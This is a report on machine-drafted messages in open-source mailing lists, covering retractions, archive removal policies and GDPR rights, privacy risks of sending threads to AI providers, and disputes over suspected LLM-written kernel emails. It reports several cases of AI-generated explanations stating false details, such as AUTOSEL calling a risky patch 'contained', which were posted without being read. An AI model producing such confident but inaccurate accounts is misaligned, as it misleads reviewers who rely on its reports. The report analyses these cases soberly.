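The developer should reply directly to the incorrect message, so that the mail headers link the two, and change the subject to something like "CORRECTION: reading status does not clear the interrupt (was: ...)". The text should quote the false sentence, withdraw it outright and give the evidence. A hurried reader won't learn from "To add some nuance to my earlier point" that the earlier claim was false. Some mail programs, including Gmail, start a new conversation when the subject changes, but the archive still links the messages. If a commit cites the incorrect message, a new commit is also needed to repair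 the code and explain why.

An error that came from a model also calls for checking the rest of the reply. The developer missed the error about the interrupt, so they probably checked the other claims no more carefully. If they correct only the sentence that someone caught, readers may assume the rest is sound.

Starting a new thread draws more attention to a problem but separates the objection from the original message. Kozlowski's objection to Sashiko's lines started a new thread with the subject "Stop false review statements", and many senior developers joined in. A reader who opens the bot's original email will probably not find that objection beneath it. To reach those readers too, someone can announce the problem in a new thread and send a one-line reply to the faulty message with a link to that thread.

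### What deletion and editing can reach

The software behind lore.kernel.org, public-inbox, has a purge command that erases a message from the archive's history but, according to its manual, should be used only "as a last resort". A second command lets an administrator edit a message to remove sensitive details. Both work only on archives the administrator controls.

Both also rewrite the git history, which disrupts everyone who mirrors the archive. According to the manual, this will "draw more attention to the sensitive data in mirrors". Anyone who kept the old version can compare the two and see which message is missing.

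In *handling GDPR requests* (April 2019), Ryabitsev reported the first request he had received under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. The message was less than a year old but already in an earlier section of the archive, and he feared that removing it would require a massive rewrite and then reindexing. Wong suggested the purge tool, which he had never used outside tests. Ryabitsev asked whether he could instead edit the emails to remove only the personal details, because they contained patches he wanted to keep for the historical record. Wong answered that the software could not do this yet. The editing command now exists, but it would not have solved the whole problem, because the person's name and address had already entered the code history through a Reported-by line.

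When someone suggested on social media that public archives should remove names and addresses, Ryabitsev-Prime replied that this would invalidate the cryptographic signatures on the messages. "How do you then know that I haven't altered a patch?" he asked. The objection is strong for patches, since a tampered patch could put malicious code into the kernel. A broken signature matters much less for an ordinary reply, and the archive's operators could mark where they removed a name.

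Cooperating mirrors copy deletions from the original archive. In the 2023 thread, Ryabitsev explained that if lore.kernel.org mirrored another project's repository, anything that project deleted would also disappear from lore. But he was reluctant to set up such mirrors because he would not be able to delete anything from them himself, which he saw as a potential liability under the GDPR. These deletions do not affect copies on marc.info, in Google's index or in subscribers' inboxes, or a model already trained on the text.

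### Written removal policies

The oldest message in the archive of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, is a test email that Tim Berners-Lee sent in 1991. According to *Twenty Years of W3C Mailing List Archives*, it reads in part, "If you get this, delete it." Several organisations have since written down when they will delete messages from their archives.

The most detailed rules are in the Apache Software Foundation's *Public Forum Archive Policy*, which covers the foundation's many open-source projects. W3C's *Mailing list policies* leave more to the judgement of its staff. Debian, a volunteer project that produces an operating system based on Linux, relies on a legal disclaimer. IETF, which standardises internet protocols such as email, relies on a privacy statement. The shortest rules are in PostgreSQL's *Archives Policy*, which covers the lists of a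 widely used database. The Linux Foundation's *Privacy Policy* applies to lore.kernel.org. These policies cover both patches and replies, and none of them treats machine-drafted messages separately.

| Archive | Who may ask | Accepted grounds | What it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache Software Foundation | Generally only the sender | Accidental disclosure of confidential information, such as a social security number | Most requests, including those to hide a sender's name, email address or phone number |
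| W3C | Anyone who can show exceptional circumstances | For example, unintended disclosure of personal or confidential information | Removal or editing in ordinary cases |
| Debian | Anyone, for spam | Spam, once Debian members have confirmed it | Any general obligation to remove published posts |
| IETF | Anyone, about their own personal data | Inaccurate data; a legal right to removal | Potentially anything the law does not require |
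| PostgreSQL | Nobody | None | Every change |
| Linux Foundation | People in Europe and other places with similar laws | Inaccurate data; erasure "in limited circumstances" | Anything outside those legal rights, at its discretion |

Under these policies, a false technical claim is almost never a reason for removal. In 2006 a poster asked W3C to take down an angry comment, explaining that she had confused two websites. Jacobs (2006), answering for W3C, sent her a link to the archive editing policy and quoted her request, so the archive gained a second message about the mistake. In another case that year, someone asked W3C to remove postings made in a company's name, and the request became a public page. The copy of the exchange with Jacobs now has a bracketed note where staff later removed the references to those postings. Readers can see from such a note that the page has changed, which they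 could not see from a silent deletion.

PostgreSQL's administrators give practical reasons for refusing all removal requests. They want an accurate history, other organisations hold copies, their software regenerates the archive from stored mailbox files, and they think volunteers' time is better spent on other work. Apache likewise tells people that changing a leaked password usually does more good than trying to get the email removed. That is sensible advice for passwords, but people can't replace a damaged reputation in the same way.

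When a draft contains a falsehood about someone else, that person most needs help, and Apache's rule that the sender should make the request fails them. On the mailing list of the North American Network Operators' Group, a man asked to have his name removed from a disrespectful post that he had not written. Merit, which then ran the list, announced in *Removal of my name* that it would replace the name in the archive. GNOME, a desktop software project, started with the opposite rule. When Cameron (2010), the secretary of its foundation, passed on a request from a man whose personal information someone else had posted, a colleague replied that GNOME did not edit or remove archived messages.

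IETF LLC, the company that administers the IETF, keeps list archives "potentially permanently" but acknowledges that individuals may have a right to removal. The final decision on removal is a legal one. When a person complained on an IETF list that everything stayed there for good, a participant replied in *Deletion request a couple of months ago* (2022) that the company's lawyers decide how to comply with the GDPR and that a list was the wrong place to ask.

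### A false statement about a named person

Suppose the machine draft also names the woman who reported the bug and adds that she "withdrew her report after admitting that she had overclocked her machine". She did neither. This statement is personal data, unlike the claim about the interrupt, and the GDPR gives her rights over it even though she didn't write it. She can exercise those rights against any controller, the law's term for whoever decides why and how to use the data. The Linux Foundation's policy names the foundation as controller for the information it holds.

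Article 16 entitles her to have inaccurate data corrected without undue delay. An archive's operator could reply that the record is accurate, since the developer did send those words. That is true of the email as a historical document, but people who find the page will use it to learn what happened to the bug, and it is wrong about that. A visible note next to the false sentence, with a link to a retraction, would preserve the document and stop it from misleading them. Adding text has some basis in the same article, which lets people complete incomplete data with a supplementary statement.

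She can ask for erasure under Article 17 if, for instance, the controller no longer needs the data, has processed it unlawfully, or has no overriding reason to keep it after she objects. The right does not apply where the controller needs the data for freedom of expression and information. Nor does it apply where the data is needed for archiving in the public interest or historical research, if erasure would seriously impair that work.

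Both exceptions help an archive keep a technical argument intact, but they are less convincing as grounds for keeping one false sentence about a bystander. The regulation's preamble describes public-interest archives as bodies with a legal duty to preserve records of lasting value, and a software project's list archive normally has no such duty. Historical research is a better reason to keep the sentence, but kernel historians could manage without her name in it. She therefore has a reasonable case for redaction and a much weaker one for removing the whole message. Individual countries may add exemptions for expression and archives, so the outcome may depend on where she brings her complaint.

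The Linux Foundation's policy also says that it keeps public records of the origin and licensing of contributions "on a perpetual basis", and the policy of LF Europe, its European affiliate, has the same wording. That purpose fits patches and their sign-offs well, but hardly a remark about overclocking in a reply. The foundation could argue, however, that the remark helps to document a technical decision, which is another purpose its policy lists.

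Volunteers at the Apache Software Foundation have drafted two incompatible answers to requests to remove messages from public lists. One draft would refuse them all as "unfounded and excessive" under Article 12(5) of the GDPR, partly because third parties already hold copies. The other would require administrators to edit or remove messages that disclose personal information covered by the GDPR. Article 12(5) does allow a controller to refuse a request, but the controller must demonstrate that it is manifestly unfounded or excessive, so a rule that refuses every request in advance looks hard to defend.

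If an archive erases the statement, the GDPR also obliges it to take reasonable steps to inform others processing the published data. The archive can write to the mirrors it knows about but cannot make them comply. The woman may benefit more from asking search engines to stop showing the page in results for her name. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case against Google that a search engine must do this when a person supplies adequate evidence that the information is manifestly inaccurate. A public retraction by the developer would be strong evidence.

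The developer is the most obvious defendant because they approved and published the sentence. In most legal systems, repeating someone else's false and damaging statement is no defence to a defamation claim, and pointing out that a model wrote it is unlikely to help. The developer also cannot rely on the GDPR's exemption for purely personal activity. In 2003 the Court of Justice refused a similar exemption to Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish parish volunteer who had described her colleagues on a web page, because anyone on the internet could read it. If the developer wrote the reply as part of their job, their employer may also be liable.

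An archive's liability for what people post depends on the country. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects a website from defamation claims over its users' posts. European law protects websites less. In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice decided a case against Russmedia, a Romanian classifieds company, after someone posted a false advertisement on its site offering a woman's sexual services. The company removed the advertisement within an hour, but other sites had already copied it. The court treated the company as a data controller and held that the rules protecting hosting services did not excuse it from its duties under the GDPR. The case involved a commercial site and highly sensitive data, so the ruling may not extend to an archive of driver reviews, but an archive that ignores a well-founded complaint takes a real risk.

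The model's provider generated the falsehood but showed it only to the developer, who chose to publish it. That choice makes it harder to hold the provider liable for the harm the email caused. The bug reporter could still complain to a regulator that the provider processes inaccurate data about her.

### What the drafting tool receives

Problems with personal data can begin before the developer sends the reply. To draft a useful reply, a model needs the reviewer's message and usually some of the earlier discussion. It doesn't need the To and Cc fields to explain an interrupt, for example, but a developer who pastes in a raw email shares those too.

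Sending an already public thread to an AI provider adds little exposure, because the provider could copy the same text from lore.kernel.org. *Mailing list etiquette*, the mailing list's own guide, calls confidentiality disclaimers on public posts "not only meaningless" but "absolutely wrong". Beyond the thread, the provider learns which developer is working on the problem and whatever private notes the developer adds to the request.

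A developer's mailbox often holds more than the public thread. The etiquette guide tells people to reply to everyone unless they have a good reason not to, such as a sensitive matter. Suppose the reviewer writes privately to say that an unreleased chip has the same fault. That message carries the same threading headers as the public ones, so a mail program will file it in the same conversation. An assistant with access to the mailbox may send the whole conversation to its provider and, worse, use the private remark in a public reply. Giving the assistant a copy of the thread downloaded from lore.kernel.org instead avoids this, because the archive has only the public messages.

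The risks are greater with security reports, which researchers often send under embargo, an agreement to keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready. In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who handles vulnerability reports for several projects, wrote to a public security list that maintainers were using LLM-based tools to develop fixes and write advisories. In the message, which Greg (2026) quotes in a reply, he warned that operators of public LLM services were known to feed prompts and results back into their training data. Other users of the same service might then find the same flaw more easily.

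Stanley's description does not apply to every service. Providers have commonly reserved the right to train on conversations from personal accounts, subject to the user's settings, while excluding business customers' data by default. A provider that does not train on a prompt may still store it for a time, and its staff may be able to read it. A volunteer with a personal subscription may have weaker protection than a colleague with a company account, so developers have to check the terms of their own accounts.

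The danger from training also depends on how long the information must stay secret. Openwall, which hosts the closed lists where researchers warn makers of Linux and other operating systems about unpublished flaws, recorded 139 embargoed reports from January to October 2026. The median embargo lasted 6.73 days and the longest 57.65. A provider would usually need more than a week to train a new model on a prompt and release it, so for most embargoes a leak of stored prompts is the more pressing danger. Training matters more for something like a private email about a colleague's illness, which doesn't become harmless after a set date.

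Some maintainers have begun to doubt that such embargoes are worthwhile. Stanley was tempted to assume that if one researcher had found a flaw with an LLM, others could trivially find it too. Coopersmith (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied that maintainers elsewhere seemed to agree, giving the Linux kernel as his first example. If a project publishes a report on arrival, a developer can give it to a model without breaching confidentiality. But an individual developer cannot make that decision for the project by pasting the report into a chat window.

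Debian has a written rule on the subject. In February 2026, the Debian developer Nussbaum proposed banning the use of generative AI with any non-public or sensitive project information. After private feedback, he narrowed the ban in *GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions* (Nussbaum, 2026) to tools that send data to untrusted providers. The first wording would have needlessly excluded models running on a developer's own computer, or on a server Debian might one day provide.

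Debian's members chose a different proposal in August. The adopted option in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) says contributors should ensure that private communications, embargoed security information, credentials and other non-public material do not reach third-party AI services without explicit authorisation. Linuxiac's *Debian Says Yes to Generative AI, but Keeps Humans Accountable* reported this as "must not", but the resolution uses the softer "should". The provision covers replies as well as patches because it concerns what goes into the tool, and it still allows local models for private threads. The resolution does not define who can authorise sharing a private email, though its author would be the natural person to ask.

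### The named sender's own exposure

Senders who give a model access to their work files can expose information about themselves and their employers. In *Remove old message in opensuse mailing list?*, Oberholtzer (2020) asked how to sanitise a 2017 post in which he had described his company's directory server while seeking help. The company's security staff had found the post. Another subscriber told him that an administrator might be able to edit the archive by hand, but that he probably had two or three copies of the post himself, plus backups. Oberholtzer knew what he had typed, but a model that can read a company's configuration files may add an internal server name to make the explanation clearer, and a sender who is checking the technical argument may not notice.

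The archive also permanently records the model's words as the sender's. Ten years later, a prospective employer or an opposing lawyer may hold the developer to a claim the model wrote, such as "I tested this on two boards". Without the original notes and the draft, the developer will struggle to show which words came from the model. A disclosure in the message is better evidence than those records because it was written before the developer had a reason to make excuses.

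Disclosure also creates a permanent record. A line that names the product and version shows which AI company's tools the developer uses. Across hundreds of messages from one firm's staff, these lines could show when the firm changed suppliers or which teams send their work to an outside service. Strangers who read "Translated with an LLM" learn that the sender may not be comfortable in English. If an employer bans outside AI tools, an honest disclosure could become evidence in a disciplinary case. The archive also keeps accusations of undisclosed AI use, whether or not they are correct.

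A sender can limit these inferences by saying what the model did and what they checked themselves, without naming the brand. A reviewer learns little from the brand about how far to trust a reply. It matters more for patches, because a maintainer may later want to find all the code that a faulty tool produced.

People also collect data from the archive for purposes the senders did not intend. In 2026 Kozlowski received promotional email from the PyTorch Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation, at an address he used only for kernel work. Ryabitsev-Prime predicted that the explanation would be an AI agent told to compile a list of interested people. The Linux Foundation instead blamed a marketing error, saying someone had marked a list meant for "technical cross-referencing" as promotional. Kozlowski replied that a public email address is still personal data under the GDPR, and asked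 the foundation to delete the harvested addresses from every database. He said it had confirmed only that it had removed them from its marketing lists.

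## Disputes over suspected machine-drafted messages

Arguments about whether an LLM wrote a message usually end without anyone finding out. But in a dispute over AUTOSEL, a tool that helps maintain older versions of the Linux kernel, the sender readily confirmed that a model had written the text.

### AUTOSEL's explanations, July 2025

Many computers run older kernel releases, called stable kernels. Their maintainers backport selected fixes, copying them from the newest version. According to *Supporting kernel development with large language models* (Corbet, 2025), the maintainers go through about 100 patches a day to find perhaps five or ten worth taking. Sasha Levin, a stable maintainer, had used versions of a tool called AUTOSEL for about eight years to narrow the choice. In May 2025 he announced that he had rewritten it around LLMs (Levin, 2025). Several models now vote on each patch,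 and humans consider the winning patches.

Jakub Kicinski, a networking maintainer, thought at least half the patches in a new batch were bad choices and asked to see why the tool had chosen them. At his suggestion, Levin began adding these reasons to the emails, below the line that marks text to be left out of the code history. They later caused the trouble, but they began as an attempt to be more open about the tool's decisions.

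On 7 July, an AUTOSEL email sent from Levin's address proposed backporting a fix for a problem that could stop computers with AMD graphics cards from going to sleep when memory ran short. The email contained the patch's own description, followed by a "YES" in capitals and a series of arguments under headings. One argument called the patch a small, contained change. Nothing in the email identified these arguments as the work of an LLM.

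Pavel Machek (2025), another kernel developer, told Levin to stop copying "AI generated nonsense" into his emails and making it look like his own writing. In a second reply, Machek disputed the word "contained" because the patch changed the conditions in which drivers run. He suspected that a model had done the analysis and Levin had only signed it, and he asked whether he was right. A third developer, Eric Biederman, suspected that an impersonator had taken over Levin's account. In a passage Machek (2025) quotes in *PM*, Biederman wrote that the text read at first like "an impassioned plea" from someone who had dealt with the problem, but that its details were false.

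Levin (2025), in *PM*, told Biederman that he hadn't read the explanation. He agreed that it was flawed but said that the patch clearly fixed a problem and that patches still went through manual review and testing before entering a stable kernel. He mostly used the models' output as a yes-or-no signal and looked at the reasons only when he didn't fully understand why the tool had picked a patch. He promised to put "LLM Analysis:" in front of future explanations.

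Biederman (2025), in *PM*, replied that he would be surprised if anyone did much manual review of many of these patches. He also looked into the links in the explanation, which Machek later called fake. They were real links to two bug reports, but the model had shortened them so much that they could not be clicked. The full addresses appeared earlier in the same email.

By then Machek had started a separate thread whose subject line called Levin a hallucinating, non-human entity with no ethics and no memory. Shuah Khan, answering for the kernel's Code of Conduct Committee in *Sasha Levin is halucinating, non human entity, has no ethics* (2025), told Machek that he was not talking to an LLM. As she understood it, Levin sent patches that he had produced with an LLM's help and discussed them on the lists himself. After a formal complaint, the committee asked Machek for a public apology. He posted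 a three-word apology, and Khan (2025), in *Code of Conduct violation complaint*, asked him to apologise to Levin directly.

Machek did not do so at first. In *Code of Conduct violation complaint*, sent on 27 July, Machek (2025) argued that he had not caused the confusion, because a human and an LLM were both writing from Levin's address and identifying themselves in the same way. In the other thread, Machek asked what Levin did to stop hallucinations from reaching the lists, and whether Levin had really reviewed the patches that carried his Signed-off-by. Machek proposed using a separate "Autosel bot" address for both the From line and the sign-off. A separate From line would have shown readers which messages came from the LLM. The sign-off is harder to change, because under the rules Levin himself proposed for AI coding tools, only a human can certify a patch's origin.

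Two days later Khan announced that the committee had found Machek's messages to be personal attacks that clearly violated the code, and that he could easily remedy this with an apology. She also called rules on disclosing LLM use "a timely and important topic" and accepted that undisclosed use can confuse people. The committee thought he should have replied to the patch constructively, opened a respectful thread or gone to the kernel's technical advisory board. Machek had replied to the patch with a direct question, though he phrased it as an accusation.

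The dispute probably ended with an apology. *Code of Conduct Committee report for April 2025* (Shuah, 2025) lists only one report about behaviour in email over those six months and records that the individual, whom it does not name, made amends. Levin kept his promise, using stronger words than he had offered. An AUTOSEL email he sent the following spring, *ALSA* (Levin, 2026), introduces its reasons with "LLM Generated explanations, may be completely bogus". The patch above that label still carries Levin's sign-off. When a developer objected in May 2026 that another patch the tool had selected made no sense in the older kernels, Levin (2026) dropped it.

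The original patch had removed a safeguard from the hibernation code and might cause "serious breakage", so Wysocki later posted a one-line repair in *PM*. Biederman had worried that the patch was under-tested and had called it small but not simple, which was a better description than the model's. But human reviewers had missed the fault too. A human had written the patch, two people had tested it and Wysocki himself had accepted it.

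This evidence concerns text attached to patches, and no one has shown that a model wrote Levin's replies. It does show that a respected maintainer sent a model's arguments under his own name without reading them. He checked the code but not the prose, and the sign-off doesn't reveal that difference. He also told Biederman that he didn't make a point of going back to correct faulty explanations, so the false one remains in the archive, with his admission further down the thread. Machek's more serious charge, that Levin applied patches without reviewing them, remains unproven. Part of Machek's complaint also long predates the LLM rewrite, since three of his examples of ignored feedback are from 2020 and 2021.

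The case also shows why labels matter even to people who judge only the code. Biederman spent time on what he took for a colleague's reasoning. If he had known that Levin treated it as a by-product, he could have gone straight to the patch.

### A new contributor, March 2026

In March 2026 a newcomer to the kernel sent about 328 emails to its mailing lists in 11 days, by an LLM's count. The emails included patches for many unrelated parts of the kernel, rapid new versions of those patches, and replies approving other people's work. On 26 March the newcomer posted a new module of about 400 lines that moves frequently used data into faster memory.

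Lorenzo Stoakes, who maintains parts of the kernel's memory management, rejected the newcomer's module and any future contributions to code where he had a say (Stoakes, 2026, *mm/damon*). He thought the newcomer was playing with a bot, collecting kernel contributions for show or, at worst, attempting a supply-chain attack. He complained that the newcomer had ignored the kernel's guidance on disclosing tools, and asked for an explanation.

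To show that the accusation had some basis, Stoakes pasted in LLM output, labelled as such. The LLM estimated a 70 to 80% chance that the module was mainly AI-made, or at least heavily AI-assisted, and about a 95% chance that all of the newcomer's contributions were AI-generated. Its output also listed details from the email headers, such as a privacy-oriented mail provider and a personal domain, as matching the pattern of a supply-chain attack.

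These figures look more exact than they are. The first analysis treated both the code's polish and a missing preposition as signs of AI, so careful work and mistakes both counted against the newcomer. The second relied mainly on volume and breadth. Sending thirty emails a day across a dozen subjects suggests that a person had help, but it doesn't show whether a model wrote the fixes or only the descriptions. Many private individuals use a personal domain with a cheap mail provider, so that detail is weak evidence.

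Other maintainers supplied better evidence. Kozlowski pointed out, in a message that Stoakes quoted, that the newcomer had recently claimed to own hardware that hobbyists can hardly get, and was now writing code for a type of memory system found mostly in large servers. He also noticed that the newcomer gave reviewers whatever confirmation they were looking for. Stoakes then found a GitHub account, apparently the newcomer's, that had commented on a problem in OpenClaw, software for running an LLM as an autonomous agent. He concluded that the maintainers were probably talking to a bot, and soon called it "pretty clear cut". The comment shows that the account's owner was interested in OpenClaw, but not that OpenClaw wrote the emails.

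The contributor replied that they were human and would add Assisted-by to anything they had used AI for. Within the hour they sent a longer answer, admitting that they had used Claude for the long commit descriptions and Gemini for the disputed module. They called the module probably the only patch they had "truly vibe coded", meaning that they had let the model write it. They said that the bug fixes were entirely their own work, denied running OpenClaw and apologised at length. They explained that they had bought the domain out of vanity and used that mail provider because it was free. They also promised to stop adding bare approval tags to other people's patches and, if they ever used AI in a review, to name the model and the prompt, which was more disclosure than anyone had asked for in a reply.

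Stoakes answered that the contributor was obviously lying, repeated the 95% estimate and told them to go away. The contributor withdrew all pending patches and said they would take a break for a couple of months.

David Hildenbrand, another memory-management maintainer, was gentler the next day. He wrote in *mm/damon* (Hildenbrand, 2026) that trust in the newcomer was now close to zero and that he still wasn't sure whether he was talking to a bot. But he also explained how a person could start again, by working slowly in one part of the kernel, using no AI for patches or their descriptions, and finding a trusted developer to confirm their identity on a video call.

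The contributor responded to his courtesy with a broader admission, writing "Yes. I do use AI!" They said they had turned to Claude because they were afraid of being torn apart by reviewers or ignored for being slow. Without help, they expected to finish one patch every two to four weeks, because they would need to understand the code. That is hard to reconcile with their claim to have written a long series of bug fixes alone in under two weeks, but it is not an admission that a model wrote them.

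On social media, Kozlowski asked whether to revert the roughly 40 commits that the kernel had already accepted, on the grounds that nobody could trust the sign-offs. Stoakes, posting as ljs, was happy with the idea. At least one maintainer took a different view of the work. On 17 April, Hiramatsu (2026), in *bootconfig*, asked Linus Torvalds to take 13 of the newcomer's changes into the next kernel, mostly cleanups with a few error-handling fixes. The request is good evidence that those changes were useful, but it doesn't show who wrote them.

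Most of the disputed material was patches, and the newcomer admitted to using AI only for patches and their descriptions. Their replies were still used as evidence against them. One commenter took phrases like "I now understand your concerns" as proof of an AI agent, though anxious beginners write that way too.

### Replies to a reviewer, May 2026

Two months later, Kozlowski complained about the two replies described at the start of this report, which he called "overly long, overly polite". By then he had joined in one argument about a suspected bot and had come to see agreeable answers as a warning sign.

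Geert Uytterhoeven, another long-standing kernel developer, was the doubter in that conversation. He first asked, a little pointedly, whether Kozlowski hadn't switched on Sashiko, the automated reviewer, for one of the lists. Kozlowski answered that Sashiko was different because it labels itself, so he doesn't have to guess whether he is making the effort for a person.

Uytterhoeven noted that both examples came from a discussion he called a "train wreck", which could also explain their style. People often write carefully, concede points and spell everything out after a long, bad-tempered argument. The messages also came from a company's address, which makes the "corporate tone" in Kozlowski's LLM analysis less surprising.

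Kozlowski insisted that native speakers don't write like that, and "non-native even less". The second claim is doubtful now that many non-native speakers use a model to polish their English. If the engineer did that here, the AI use was fairly light and the engineer did the thinking. Kozlowski's other complaint, that one of the replies did not address his comments, is much stronger. Anyone can check it by reading the thread, and it would be a fair criticism whoever wrote the reply.

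The sender did not answer or apologize in that conversation, and nobody ruled on the dispute. The case is better evidence of how an experienced maintainer reacts when he believes a model is answering him than of whether a model wrote the replies.

### Answers to users' questions on OpenStack's list

Some time after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Jeremy Stanley raised the problem on the mailing list of OpenStack, an open-source system for running cloud computing services. In *Posting results from generative "AI" (LLM) queries*, he wrote that the list had recently received many very enthusiastic answers to users' questions. He said people seemed to be pasting the questions into an LLM and passing off the results as their own experience.

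Several open-source projects share names, and some of the answers described the wrong one. This gave him a better clue than enthusiasm, because it suggested that the people posting them didn't know the difference. Someone searching the web in a hurry could make the same mistake, but these posters claimed to have run the software, and someone who had would not confuse the projects.

Stanley deliberately named nobody, so no accused person had to defend themselves, and no one replied in the thread to give their side. He asked everyone to say when their information came from another source, and which one, but he didn't want an AI policy for the list. His request would apply equally to an answer copied from an old forum post, so he could make it without proving that anybody had used an LLM.

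Stanley's reason for asking also explains what users lose. People write to the list after trying everything else, probably including a chatbot, hoping to reach someone who has had the same problem. A pasted chatbot answer gives them what they already had, and the claim of experience makes them trust it more. Stanley gave no count or examples, so his message can't show how common the practice was.

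### AFRINIC and the case for judging conduct

AFRINIC, the registry that distributes internet addresses in Africa, develops its policies on an open mailing list. In July 2026, participants were arguing about large numbers of messages and allegations of a coordinated bot campaign. One participant objected that the discussion had the wrong focus, and said the community should judge messages by whether they make a distinct, relevant argument supported by evidence. It should act directly against repetition or excessive traffic, whatever tool the sender used, and anyone alleging a bot campaign should have to provide evidence, the participant argued.

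The same participant worried that a small group who know the procedures and the accepted way of talking come to dominate lists that are formally open. If that group is also allowed to dismiss messages for sounding like an LLM, newcomers and people writing in a second language will suffer first. The participant suggested a shared page that sets out the arguments for and against each proposal. AI would group similar submissions, and contributors could appeal against how it classified theirs.

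Much of this would have helped in the other disputes. Stoakes could have objected to thirty emails a day, and Kozlowski to an answer that missed his point, without deciding who had written the messages. A rule about conduct is also easier to enforce, because a moderator can apply it using only the messages.

The participant's test works less well where readers need to know about the person, as maintainers do when they ask a developer to explain a design. On a policy list, the number of separate people behind a position may also matter. One person with an LLM could send twenty different, relevant and well-supported messages under twenty names, and each would pass the test. The proposed page would help if those running the process weighed arguments without regard to how many people made them, but people also judge a policy by who is willing to live with it.

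### Why denials settle so little

When the newcomer to the kernel promised Hildenbrand that he was talking to a real human, Hildenbrand replied, with a smile, "That's exactly, what I would say if I were a bot". He was right, and this leaves an innocent person with no convincing reply. A flat denial is easy to write, and a model can write one. A partial admission, such as the newcomer's, can look like honesty or like an attempt to concede as little as possible.

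The video call that Hildenbrand suggested would establish that a person exists but not who wrote last week's email, though a maintainer could use the call to ask about the code. Corbet (2025), in *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development*, quotes another developer, Al Viro, as saying that for any patch "there must be somebody able to handle active questioning". Questioning by email is a weaker test than it used to be. In the same debate, Hildenbrand feared that contributors who couldn't explain their code would just pass his questions to the tool that wrote it, and Kozlowski complained about something very similar nine months later.

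Readers also disagree about which features suggest that a model wrote something. In the social media thread about the March newcomer, Corbet complained about a different newcomer who had sent him 1,000 lines of uncommented JavaScript, which he took to be a machine's work. Another developer, apparently speaking of the same person, thought the newcomer had probably written much of it, because LLMs usually add comments. The analysis that Stoakes had posted listed too many comments as a sign of AI. Experiments are needed to measure how accurate such judgements are, because in most of these disputes nobody learned the right answer.

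### What suspicion costs each side

Maintainers mostly complained about lost time. Stoakes hated the "asymmetry" of having to respond to people who can send far more mail than he can answer. Hildenbrand wrote that the kernel is short of reviewers, not code, so a stream of quick patches uses up scarce review time even if each patch is harmless. Reviewers accept slow work with beginners because some of them later become reviewers, a benefit that is lost when the advice goes to a model instead.

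Hildenbrand added that writing the explanation of a patch by hand often makes the author notice a missing case or an overcomplicated design. This argument applies even to a newcomer who uses AI only for descriptions. He would rather read a clumsy text by someone who had learned something from writing it. The same could be true of a reply to a reviewer, since developers sometimes discover that a decision was wrong while working out how to defend it.

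A mistaken accusation mostly harms people with little standing. Levin has a long record and colleagues who know him, so the subject line calling him a non-human entity was insulting but unlikely to make anyone doubt his existence. The March newcomer had neither, and a senior maintainer called them a liar, a possible attacker and a bot in threads that anyone can search by name. If the contributor's account was broadly true, the list drove away someone who had misused a tool and sent far too much mail, and left a much worse charge on record. The maintainers were right to be alarmed if the account was false. Kozlowski had in mind the case of Jia Tan, a helpful contributor who spent about two years earning trust in a widely used compression library before planting a back door that developers discovered in 2024.

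Stoakes agreed with Kozlowski that a person who lies once may be lying about other things, but he warned that all this could lead to "a fair bit of paranoia" and that accusers should need fairly strong evidence. He thought the March evidence was overwhelming. In a later argument over another newcomer's series, some people objected to how he had pushed back. Stoakes conceded that one of his messages had been more strident, though he considered it reasonable in context.

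The kernel's formal process offers little help to someone in the newcomer's position. Shuah (2026), in *Code of Conduct Committee report for October 2025*, lists no finding about behaviour in email for the six months to the end of March 2026. That period ended five days after the accusation, so the report would not include a later complaint, but a newcomer under suspicion has good reasons not to file one.

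### How representative these disputes are

This record includes a message only if somebody suspected it and complained in public. A machine draft gives nobody a reason to complain if its sender has checked it well and it answers the question, or if it is careless but happens to sound like its sender. Some disputes may concern text that a person wrote unaided. The cases therefore can't show what share of replies come from LLMs, whether such replies are worse than others on average, or how often an accusation is correct.

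The five cases also overlap. Three come from the Linux kernel, where reviewers are unusually busy and blunt, and Kozlowski took a leading part in two of them. His experience in March may have shaped what he saw in May, so the second case only weakly confirms the first. Two of the three kernel cases are mainly about patches. Direct evidence about replies comes from Kozlowski's two examples, Stanley's general description and the AFRINIC thread, and no sender confirmed using a model in any of these.

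Levin's admission shows that unread machine text has gone out under a maintainer's name, and the newcomer's shows that at least one person used a model because they were afraid of the reviewers. To learn how common either is, someone would have to survey a random sample of people who post to these lists and promise not to publish their names.

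## Systems that send machine-written messages to kernel lists

Some mail on the kernel's lists is openly machine-written. Syzbot, Google's automated bug finder, proposes patches with explanations, after a person has approved them. Sashiko, an LLM-based reviewer, replies to patches with reviews under its own name, and nobody checks them first. SeongJae Park, who maintains DAMON, a memory-monitoring part of the kernel, also replies to patches by forwarding Sashiko's reviews from his own address with his comments added.

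| Arrangement | Name on the message | Human check before public posting | What the message discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syzbot's patches until 21 May 2026 | Syzbot as sender and author | A reviewer approves the patch on a separate list | The bot's name, the models used and a link to the AI job |
| Syzbot's patches since then | The approving reviewer as author, possibly with syzbot still as sender | The same | The tools used and a link to the AI job |
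| Sashiko's reviews | Sashiko | None | The bot's name |
| Park's forwarded reviews | Park | Park reads the review and responds to it | A label in the subject and text, and a footer about the draft |

### How syzbot's patches reach the lists

Syzbot tests the kernel by fuzzing, or feeding it unusual inputs until something breaks. In *Automating Kernel Bug Fixes* (2026), Aleksandr Nogikh, who works on syzbot at Google, puts its output at around 1,500 new findings a year. Nogikh points out that even when the cause of a bug is obvious, someone still has to draft, test and send the patch.

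In slides for an earlier Linux Plumbers Conference, a yearly meeting of kernel developers, the team made high precision a condition of any 2026 pilot of its AI patches. They also planned a manual or "semi-manual" review before patches reached the kernel's main list, and asked maintainers what they would require of such patches. By February 2026 the team had a working framework, which Vyukov (2026) announced to syzbot's developers in *syzkaller AI agentic framework and MCP server*. Its agents can browse and edit the source code, build a kernel and run the small program that triggers a bug, so they can test a fix before anyone reads it.

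Each candidate patch goes first to a moderation list, where human reviewers comment on it in ordinary language. An AI agent interprets the comments, answers questions and produces new versions. Reviewers type "#syz reject" if they think the patch is hopeless, or "#syz upstream" if they are satisfied with it. When a reviewer types "#syz upstream", syzbot adds that reviewer's Signed-off-by and forwards the patch to the public lists.

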